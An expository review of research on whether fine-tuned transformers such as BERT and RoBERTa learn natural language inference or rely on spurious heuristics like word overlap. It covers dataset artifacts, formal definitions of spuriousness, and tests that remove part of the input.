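# Do fine-tuned transformers learn inference or spurious heuristics? The evidence from natural language understanding

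## The task, the models and the two readings of their success

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how the meaning of one sentence, the premise, relates to that of another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it implies that the hypothesis is false, and neutral if it implies neither. An inference counts as good if a typical reader would draw it using background knowledge, even if it doesn't follow by strict logic.

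Researchers use NLI to measure language understanding because it requires few other skills. A system has to handle word meaning, quantifiers, tense, negation and syntax, but it doesn't have to write text or search documents. From 2018 on, transformers (the family of neural networks that also underlies today's chatbots) scored close to human annotators on the standard NLI test sets, and above them on some related tests. The same kind of model gave wrong answers on very simple sentence pairs from outside those test sets. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether such models learned to draw inferences or learned simpler rules that usually give the same answer.

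McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give one example of each label from a widely used dataset:

- Entailment: "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him". Whoever turned back to him turned to him.
- Contradiction: "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me". The two cannot both be true.
- Neutral: "okay well i live in Carrollton" and "I have a house in Carrollton". The speaker may own a house there or rent a flat.

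A rule that involves no understanding labels all three examples correctly. It assigns "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "never". Otherwise, it assigns "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and "neutral" if not. A decision rule like this, which gives the right label on most training examples but is not valid for the task, is called a heuristic or, in many papers, a shortcut. This one fails on the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". It assigns "entailment" because all the words match, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

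### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most studies of the question have used Google's transformer BERT or a close relative. Devlin, Chang and colleagues built the original model in two stages (*BERT*, 2018).

Pre-training comes first and uses no human labels, for entailment or anything else. The text consisted of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model's weights to improve its prediction of the originals from the words on both sides. The model also learns to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text or came from somewhere else. Both exercises encourage the model to learn information about words and grammar that helps prediction.

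Fine-tuning then adapts the pre-trained weights to one task with labelled examples. For NLI, the premise and the hypothesis enter the model as a single sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. After the last layer, the marker's position holds a vector C, which has 768 numbers in the smaller of the two BERT models. A three-way classifier sits on top, with one row of 768 weights, w, for each label. The product of C with each row is that label's score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities:

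p(label k) = exp(w_k · C) / Σ_j exp(w_j · C)

Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights to lower the loss, which is −log p(correct label) for each training example. Only the classifier's 2,304 weights are new, and the other 110 million start from their pre-trained values. For the dataset MNLI, three passes over about 393,000 labelled pairs are enough, and they take at most an hour on one of Google's machine-learning chips.

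The smaller BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and the larger one, with 340 million weights, scored 86.7%. OpenAI's GPT had scored 82.1%. Pre-training contributes a great deal to this accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained the smaller BERT from random weights on the same pairs and got 67.9%.

The training loss does not depend on how the model arrives at a label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) therefore argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that training does little to make a model learn more than a heuristic when that heuristic often yields the correct label. How often heuristics succeed depends on who wrote the examples and how they wrote them.

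### How the datasets came about

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), the first very large NLI corpus. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs.

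In earlier collections, it was often unclear whether two sentences referred to the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Captions solved this problem because both sentences describe the same scene, which usually makes the reference clear. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without seeing the writer's. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

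The drawback of using captions was narrow language, since they describe visible scenes and seldom mention beliefs or past events. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, applied the same method to more varied premises. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

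In both corpora, people wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so their writing habits could differ from label to label. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed sentence. Such habits can create a link between input and label, which researchers call an annotation artifact. It is one kind of spurious correlation, a link that holds in a dataset but not in the task in general.

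In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a live model would get wrong. The writer kept trying until the model failed or the attempts ran out (five in the first of three rounds, ten in the others). Other workers then checked that the target label was correct. The model was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in each later round. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Each group had also been trained on examples from the earlier rounds. The test set has 3,200 pairs, all of which fooled the model and passed the check.

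Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a paraphrase dataset rather than an NLI one. It contains roughly 400,000 labelled pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the task is to determine whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. The Center for Data Innovation gives an example of an equivalent pair: "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question asking which of the two to learn first. A word-matching heuristic does well here too. Tu and colleagues found only 247 pairs in the training data that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. It is less clear how the labels were produced than for the other datasets. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had no access to the original labelling material and found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels.

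MNLI and QQP are both part of *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine existing datasets. Four take the form of NLI, three concern similarity or paraphrase, and the other two involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favourable. Research groups upload their predictions to a server, which scores them and averages over the nine tasks. GLUE also has a small diagnostic set that does not count towards the score. Experts made it by slightly editing real sentences, so that premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words but the correct label varies.

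SNLI and MNLI are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluates large language models on both.

### Above the human baseline, below chance

The dispute became hard to avoid in 2019. To find out how well people do on GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test examples. Some of their figures for May 2019:

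| Test | People | BERT (larger model) | Variant of BERT trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| QQP, accuracy | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |

Two months later the best system averaged 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human average. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report this score in *SuperGLUE*, which introduced a harder successor to GLUE.

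The system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks, so "better than people" needs qualifying. On QQP, people were at a disadvantage that has little to do with understanding, because they had to guess at unclear labelling rules from 20 examples, while the models had 364,000 examples to learn them from. In May 2019 people were still ahead on WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles in NLI form with 634 training examples and no simple cues. No system on the leaderboard could then beat always giving the more common label. Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline conservative. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines on such benchmarks are not reliable, and notes that some of the human scores on SuperGLUE rest on 100 test examples per task.

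Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT on only 500 MNLI examples, and its accuracy fell to 61.8%. The crowd workers had needed 20 examples, because they could already draw inferences and only had to learn what the task required. BERT's score depended heavily on the labelled data, so the peculiarities of that data matter a great deal.

All the GLUE scores come from in-distribution testing, where the test examples are produced in the same way as the training examples. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples produced differently. Even for MNLI's mismatched test set, which has new genres, workers wrote the hypotheses under essentially the same instructions, so any habits in their writing are likely to appear there too. BERT scores only about one point lower on this set than on the matched set, which shows that the model can handle new subject matter but leaves open whether it relies on artifacts.

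Models did much worse on tests that were produced differently. On GLUE's own diagnostic set, the best systems of 2019 scored 0.42 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and uninformed guessing earns 0. Six language-technology researchers, a stronger comparison group than the crowd workers, scored 0.80. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested the resulting models on pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer. All the models scored about 84% on MNLI, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would get 50%. BERT had not passed the human average, but stronger models had trouble as well. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI, and it scored 90.8% on MNLI but 31.1% on ANLI, slightly worse than guessing among three labels.

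The ANLI test pairs were chosen because a model of the same family misclassified them, so a low score is partly a result of selection and doesn't show how often RoBERTa errs on ordinary text. Sentences with swapped subjects and objects are better evidence of a systematic fault, because they weren't chosen for being ones BERT got wrong and they require only the most basic grammar.

### What the two readings claim

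The heuristics reading is that a fine-tuned model's answers depend on features, such as shared words, that happen to go with certain labels in the training data, and that the model scores well because the test set contains the same correlations. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen argued for this reading for NLI. They built a challenge set on which three heuristics fail, and found that BERT and three older models behaved as if they had adopted those heuristics rather than the correct rules of inference. Their claim is about what these models had learned from MNLI. They left open whether the architecture or the training data contributed more to the failure, but pointed to evidence that much of it came from the data.

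Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, defend a stronger version of the heuristics reading. They trained and tested BERT on artificial logic problems, which crowd workers' habits could not influence. BERT still did almost perfectly on problems sampled in the same way as its training data, but badly on the same kind of problem sampled differently. They conclude that it had learned statistical features of the problems. They argue that such features are inherent in logic problems, so removing them all from the data is infeasible.

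On the inference reading, a transformer can learn to apply valid rules if its training examples call for them. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa on short sets of facts and if-then rules in simple English. It reached 99% accuracy, and 95% or more on questions that needed longer chains of rules than any in training. In *Leap-Of-Thought*, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) tested reasoning that also requires knowledge missing from the input. When the input stated that mammals have belly buttons but not that whales are mammals, their model could still answer that a whale has a belly button. It also combined kinds of inference that it had practised only separately.

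Much of this evidence is compatible. A model can pick up heuristics from MNLI and still be capable of learning inference from data designed to teach it, so McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen need not disagree with Clark, Tafjord and Richardson. The disagreement is over the logic problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that results like those of Clark and of Talmor do not show that models reliably reproduce the correct reasoning, since high accuracy on problems sampled one way can disappear when the problems are sampled another way.

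Other researchers hold views in between. Tu and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on counterexamples, training examples where the heuristic gives the wrong label. MNLI contains a few hundred that resemble the challenge pairs, and pre-trained models generalise from them. When Tu and colleagues removed enough of these counterexamples, most of the models fell back to near-random accuracy on the challenge set. On this view, pre-training makes a model better at learning from rare evidence, but the model still needs that evidence.

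Min and colleagues ask whether BERT already has the necessary grammar before fine-tuning. On their "missed connection" hypothesis, BERT extracts the structure of a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples showing that structure matters for the label. On their "representational inadequacy" hypothesis, pre-training never supplied the relevant grammar. A few added examples of one construction should help with many constructions if the first hypothesis is right, but only with that construction if the second is. Adding about 400 pairs with subject and object swapped improved results on several other constructions but hardly at all on passive sentences. Min and colleagues therefore think that each hypothesis may be true of some parts of grammar, which would mean that a model learns inference in part.

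### Three things "learned inference" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which covers at least three different achievements.

One reading of a model's success is that it behaves correctly, which means that it gives the right answer on all relevant inputs, however it gets there. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson claim this for a limited range of problems. They say that their model reproduces the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and they expressly leave open whether it is "actually" reasoning. Challenge sets, ANLI and fresh samples of logic problems all test for correct behaviour. These tests are better at refuting the claim than at establishing it. A consistent failure on subject-object swaps shows that the model handles those sentences incorrectly, but success on any finite test leaves other inputs untried. Whether a model behaves correctly also depends on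 which inputs count as relevant. If a model trained on MNLI is only given text like MNLI's, a heuristic may serve it well.

Another is a preference for the valid rule when several rules fit the training data. Suppose every training pair whose words all match is a case of entailment. The overlap heuristic and real inference then give the same answer on all of those pairs, so training on them does not favour either one. The model's answer on a swapped pair depends on its inductive bias, a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Min and colleagues ultimately want a model whose bias favours syntax even when overlap gives high accuracy in training, because a person would hardly ignore syntax altogether. Experiments that vary the number of counterexamples provide evidence about this preference, and repeated training runs on the same data show whether it is stable.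 A model without the preference may still behave correctly if the data contain enough counterexamples to rule out the heuristics, so success after adding counterexamples is weak evidence about bias.

The most demanding sense is that the model carries out a valid procedure internally, for example by applying one rule, storing the result and using it in the next step. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can in principle do this for their logic problems by setting its weights by hand so that each layer performs one step of the deduction. The resulting model solved every problem, but training did not produce weights that behave this way. They infer this from the trained model's failures, and the inference is sound, because a model that executed the correct procedure throughout would not fail on a new sample of the same problems. Correct answers, however, would not prove that a model uses the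 procedure, since they could come from a large stock of partial rules that happens to cover every case anyone has tried. Distinguishing a valid procedure from such a stock of rules requires studies of the model's internal states, above all interventions, which change part of an input or an internal state to see whether the output depends on it.

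## When is a correlation spurious? Formal arguments

On the heuristics reading, models rely on spurious correlations, which do not hold in the task "in general". That phrase is hard to define because nobody has a complete list of the sentence pairs that belong to NLI. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it has no direct causal basis, but machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 4% of them. More common objections were that a correlation fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or would play no part in a person's judgement (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends mostly on what the developer wants the model to do and is rarely a property of the data itself.

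### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed the strictest definition. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. The features they have in mind are mostly individual words. A task is a competency problem if, for every feature x_i and every label y,

p(y | x_i) = 1 / (number of labels)

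Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict a label, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. In NLI, "sleeping" should leave all three labels equally likely, and so should "not". A film review containing "amazing" may be sarcastic or may negate the word, so a competent reader wouldn't judge the review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in favourable reviews, and that using it makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. But they want to measure understanding, and a model that exploits the correlation has learned how often reviewers choose a word rather than how words form meanings.

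Datasets depart from this condition because people write them, and a simple model of a biased writer shows how. Take a task with two labels and a word that is uninformative at the start, so that half of the candidate examples containing it have label 1 and half have label 0. The writer keeps all those with label 1 but rejects each one with label 0 with probability r. Out of every two candidates, one with each label, 1 + (1 − r) survive on average, so in the finished dataset

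p(label 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share, 1 / (2 − r), is 0.5 without bias, 0.56 if r is 0.2, and 1 if the writer rejects every example with label 0. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share, but it reduces the random variation around it, so even a slight bias becomes detectable in a large enough dataset. Gardner and colleagues use rejection to represent the outcome of many habits, including those that the instructions encourage. They don't suggest that people actually write by rejecting examples.

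To detect such a bias, they compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses and 45% of them have the label "contradiction", when a third would be expected. The denominator is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 1,000), or about 0.0149, so z is about 0.1167 / 0.0149 = 7.8. With the same 45% but only 20 hypotheses, z is 1.1, which could easily be due to chance.

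SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and testing them all at the usual significance level would produce many false positives. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which gives a z threshold of about 5. A word that occurs 1,000 times exceeds this threshold when about 41% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 100,000 times, 34.1% is enough, so a high z can be strong evidence of a very small correlation.

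Earlier studies had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a dataset with balanced labels depends on p̂ but not on n. The new test identified many more words in SNLI. "Nobody", which nearly always appears with one label, was already known, but the words with the highest values were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for entailment. Together, such cues can predict many of the labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% accuracy on SNLI for a model given only the hypotheses.

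Gardner and colleagues also tested whether a model learns these correlations. They gave ALBERT, a relative of BERT fine-tuned on SNLI, inputs with a single word in one sentence and nothing in the other. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural. The result shows which label the model favors when it sees only that word, and the word's effect within a full sentence pair may be smaller.

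Hypotheses written by a language model have the same problem. *FinNLI* (2025) applies the test to financial sentence pairs generated with Meta's Llama, where "may" had a z of 94.69 for the neutral label. Filtering the data lowered the value for "might" from 56.75 to 25.82. The strongest remaining correlation was between entailment and an overlap of more than half the words, with a z of 35.18. The z values don't distinguish correlations that come from Llama's habits from those that come from what the words mean. A hypothesis with "may" makes a weaker claim, for example, which could affect the correct label.

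### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing a dataset cannot remove all of these correlations, and that removing them all would be undesirable. Balancing means adding or removing examples until no word predicts a label, and it is the obvious remedy if all these correlations are artifacts.

They give a sentiment dataset of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the data meet the competency condition exactly. A model can still get every training example right by memorising the two-word phrases. It will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would rule out this strategy, but every phrase would then be positive as often as negative, leaving nothing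 to learn. Likewise, real text has no signal left once every combination of words up to the length of the longest document is balanced.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) makes the point more exact by dividing what two features reveal about a label into information unique to each, redundant information present in both, and synergistic information that only the combination provides. In the four phrases, all the information is synergistic, so it remains when single words are balanced but not when pairs are.

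The example shows that a dataset can satisfy Gardner and colleagues' condition and still let a model score well by memorising, so a high score on a balanced dataset does not prove competence. This doesn't refute their argument, because their condition only requires single features to be uninformative.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing is undesirable because texts leave much unsaid. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though not if it's something they didn't want. When a text gives no further details, a good reader assumes the usual case, and Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to have such fallback knowledge. A model could not learn it from a dataset in which gifts went with happiness and unhappiness equally often. They would rather models did not learn social stereotypes, however, and they grant that balancing removes some correlations and can improve generalisation. Their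 objection is strong for training data but weaker for test data, because a researcher can train a model on natural text and still use a balanced test set to check whether it does more than assume the usual case.

A correlation that remains in the training data can stop a network from learning the correct rule, at least if the network is small. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative alone, as in a competency problem. A third input agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples, the counterexamples. The paper proves that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. If λ falls towards zero quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and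 0% on counterexamples, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the third input were uninformative. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, with a constant λ, the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the spurious one. These results fit Tu and colleagues' emphasis on counterexamples, although the network in the proof is not pre-trained.

### Informative features and invariant labels

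Gardner and colleagues treat all single-word correlations alike. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that "the pizza was amazing" contains two different kinds. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would probably reverse it. Eisenstein therefore distinguishes informativeness from invariance. A feature is informative if the label's probabilities depend on it. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label.

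He uses a toy grammar to show that neither property determines the other. Each sentence consists of a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The combinations pizza–positive and sushi–negative each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two each have (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.2, 60% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The food is therefore informative about the sentiment, but swapping it never changes the sentiment. This correlation is spurious in the classical sense, and it is fragile because α could easily have the opposite sign among other reviewers.

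Conversely, a feature can affect the label without being informative on its own, but only if the data are perfectly balanced. Suppose speakers express praise equally often with a plain positive adjective ("was delicious") and a negated negative one ("wasn't disappointing"), and do the same for criticism. Then neither the negation nor the adjective is informative alone, although changing either one reverses the label. Real speakers don't use the two forms equally often. If they use the plain form nine times out of ten, 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, even if the dataset designer introduced no bias. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must be informative for its correlation with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that being informative isn't sufficient. Identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task.

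His analysis also raises a problem for the view that models learn spurious heuristics. Researchers became interested in spurious correlations in NLI partly because negation words predict contradiction. In the toy grammar, negation and adjectives have the same status under both criteria, so neither criterion explains why a model would rely on one and not the other.

Some methods try to work without such knowledge by looking for correlations that vary between sources of data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested invariant risk minimisation, which penalises a model for using features whose link to the label changes from one training set to another. The study planted correlations that arose in three ways: the label produced the feature, a hidden third factor influenced both, or the selection of examples linked the two. In all three cases, the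 method improved accuracy when the correlation was reversed at test time. Accuracy was then 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than with ordinary training, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on in-distribution data.

However, someone has to supply training sets in which the correlation differs. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker and others had earlier treated the genres of MNLI as separate sources and gained little, perhaps because the workers' writing habits were much the same in every genre. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a similar limit. Its method looks for spurious factors in the weight changes from fine-tuning, but its guarantee does not hold for natural correlations, and someone who knows the domain still has to judge what to remove.

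### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal directly with negation. They describe each feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity: among examples that have the feature and the label, how likely is it that changing the feature changes the label?
- The probability of sufficiency: among examples that have neither, how likely is it that adding the feature produces the label?

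A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the label. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction label but not sufficient. For example, "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts "The differential will not grow", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't reliably create a contradiction.

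Word overlap belongs in the same category. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", removes the entailment. High overlap is still not sufficient for entailment, as the example of the doctor and the lawyer in the previous section shows. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a comparable shortcut in an artificial graph-search task, where the model used relevant features in the wrong way.

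Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that context can modify the effect of almost any feature, so on a strict reading nearly everything in language is spurious, much as Gardner and colleagues hold. But a model should ignore only the irrelevant features, since it has to use the necessary ones together with the rest of the sentence. The correlation between negation and contradiction in NLI data comes from both the meaning of "not" and the workers' habit of negating the premise.

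The distinction affects whether balancing the labels is enough to make a model generalize. Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to some MNLI hypotheses as an irrelevant feature, and compared it with word overlap. For each feature, they split the examples into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained RoBERTa on one group and tested it on the other. Whether the training examples had exclamation marks made little difference. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially cases of entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because of a synonym, but inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires some knowledge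 of geography. Balancing the labels removed the correlation but did not give the model the knowledge it lacked.

### What a test has to show

A model therefore errs when it treats negation or word overlap as sufficient evidence, not when it uses them as evidence at all, since people use both. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the label. An invariance test suits the director's name but not negation, because removing "not" should change the answer. To show that a model relies on negation wrongly, a researcher needs examples that contain a negation word but where the label it usually goes with is incorrect.

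A model may mislabel a high-overlap pair for reasons other than reliance on overlap. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It labelled 56.2% correctly on the challenge set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, but 93.6% on pairs taken from MNLI itself. The challenge set includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some errors may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap. The MNLI pairs may also be too easy, because up to a fifth of a hypothesis's words could be absent from the premise, and one such word, such as "never", might be enough to reveal the label.

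Formal work from 2026 has moved in the same direction, from the data to the model. *UNMASK* (2026) counts any dependence between an attribute and a label as an artifact, but treats the attributes that a trained model actually exploits as a smaller set, which needs a separate causal analysis. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut only relative to a particular model and a competing feature. They look at pairs of examples on which the two features conflict. For feature k, they take the pairs that differ in k but agree in the other feature, and compute

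S_k = (share of pairs given the same prediction) − (share with the same correct label)

The shortcut bias is (S_β − S_α)/2, where α is the suspected shortcut and β is the competing feature. Suppose an NLI model with two labels, entailment or not, uses only overlap, and let α be overlap and β the true relation between the sentences. When two examples differ in overlap but have the same correct label, the model gives different answers, so S_α is −1. When they have the same overlap but different correct labels, it gives the same answer, so S_β is 1 and the bias is 1, the maximum. A model that is always right has a bias of 0, even if it uses overlap in its computation.

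Li and colleagues prove that a feature which always matches the correct label is never a shortcut under their definition. They also prove that if such a feature exists, every model with an accuracy above zero but below 100% has some shortcut relative to it. On this definition, saying that a model uses "a shortcut" adds nothing to saying that it makes mistakes. The claim is informative only when a researcher names the feature in advance and predicts which examples the model will get wrong.

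## Tests that remove part of the input

Researchers can look for heuristics without guessing which ones a model uses. They remove something a person would need, such as the premise, the word order or all the nouns, and measure how far accuracy falls. If accuracy stays well above chance, the remaining input must still contain information about the label. Some studies train a new model on the reduced input, which gives evidence about the dataset. Others train a model on complete inputs and reduce only the test input, which can also give evidence about that model.

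### Hypotheses without premises

The hypothesis alone should not reveal an NLI label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier, fastText, on hypotheses only. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and 53.9% of MNLI's matched pairs, although always giving the most common label would score only about 35%. They suggested how workers had produced the annotation artifacts behind this result:

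- Entailment: general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably substituted for words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach".
- Neutral: plausible additions that the premise doesn't settle, such as "tall", "favorite" or a clause giving a reason.
- Contradiction: negation words such as "nobody" and "no", and words such as "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. "Cat" is on the list too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

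The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The SNLI instructions' example of an entailed caption, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the strongest cues for entailment. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. Some writers also reused the premise's words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. But no single habit dominates. In MNLI, for example, each of the five words most closely tied to contradiction occurs in at most 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses.

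In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that predates BERT on ten datasets without the premises. On six of them, it was more accurate than always choosing the most common label, and it scored 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. The reasons varied by dataset. In one, many of the hypotheses that were not entailed were ungrammatical, because the dataset's makers had created them by inserting unsuitable words. In another, the network could predict labels from how plausible the hypotheses were, since "experts were sentient" is probably true and "the campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues accept that such world knowledge may be part of understanding language, unlike a link between bad grammar and a label.

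The 61.6% accuracy on SNLI hypotheses mentioned in the previous section came from ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reported in December 2025 that the model scored 89.4% when it was also given the premises. Some two-word phrases in the training hypotheses predicted the label perfectly. For example, "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times, always in contradictions. The paper argues that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a model could also score 55% by comparing the premise with the hypothesis and often getting the comparison wrong.

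The two accuracies limit how much the hypothesis cues can explain. Even if the model with premises was right on every pair that the hypothesis-only model got right, it must also have been right on another 89.4 − 61.6 = 27.8% of all pairs, which is 72% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

Gururangan and colleagues tested three models from before BERT on pairs they had sorted by difficulty. A pair was easy if fastText labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best model scored 93.4% on easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on hard ones, and 87.6% and 64.1% on MNLI's matched set. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but a model that always gave fastText's answer would score 0% on the hard pairs, so the models must also have made substantial use of the premises or of cues that fastText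 missed.

Removing the easy pairs from the training data would replace old artifacts with new ones. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would become a cue for the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that artifacts don't make any individual example wrong. For instance, "dog" does entail "animal", and a model has to learn that.

### Shuffled and missing words

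In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) kept all the words but changed their order. They tested models trained on normal MNLI on 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, with every word moved from its original position. For 98.7% of the pairs, the larger RoBERTa model gave the original label to at least one version. This figure means little, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly give the original label at least once in 100 attempts.

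The average is more informative. RoBERTa gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions of pairs it had labelled correctly. A model that ignored word order would have kept the label for all of them, so RoBERTa uses word order to some extent, and more than an older network that kept the label for 84.2%.

Two NLI experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and matched the original labels on 58.1% and 37.8% of them. The experts' scores show that people find the task hard, but comparing them with RoBERTa's is unfair because Sinha and colleagues had chosen only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa got right. A scrambled sentence arguably has no meaning that could entail anything, so "correct" here only means matching the label of the original pair.

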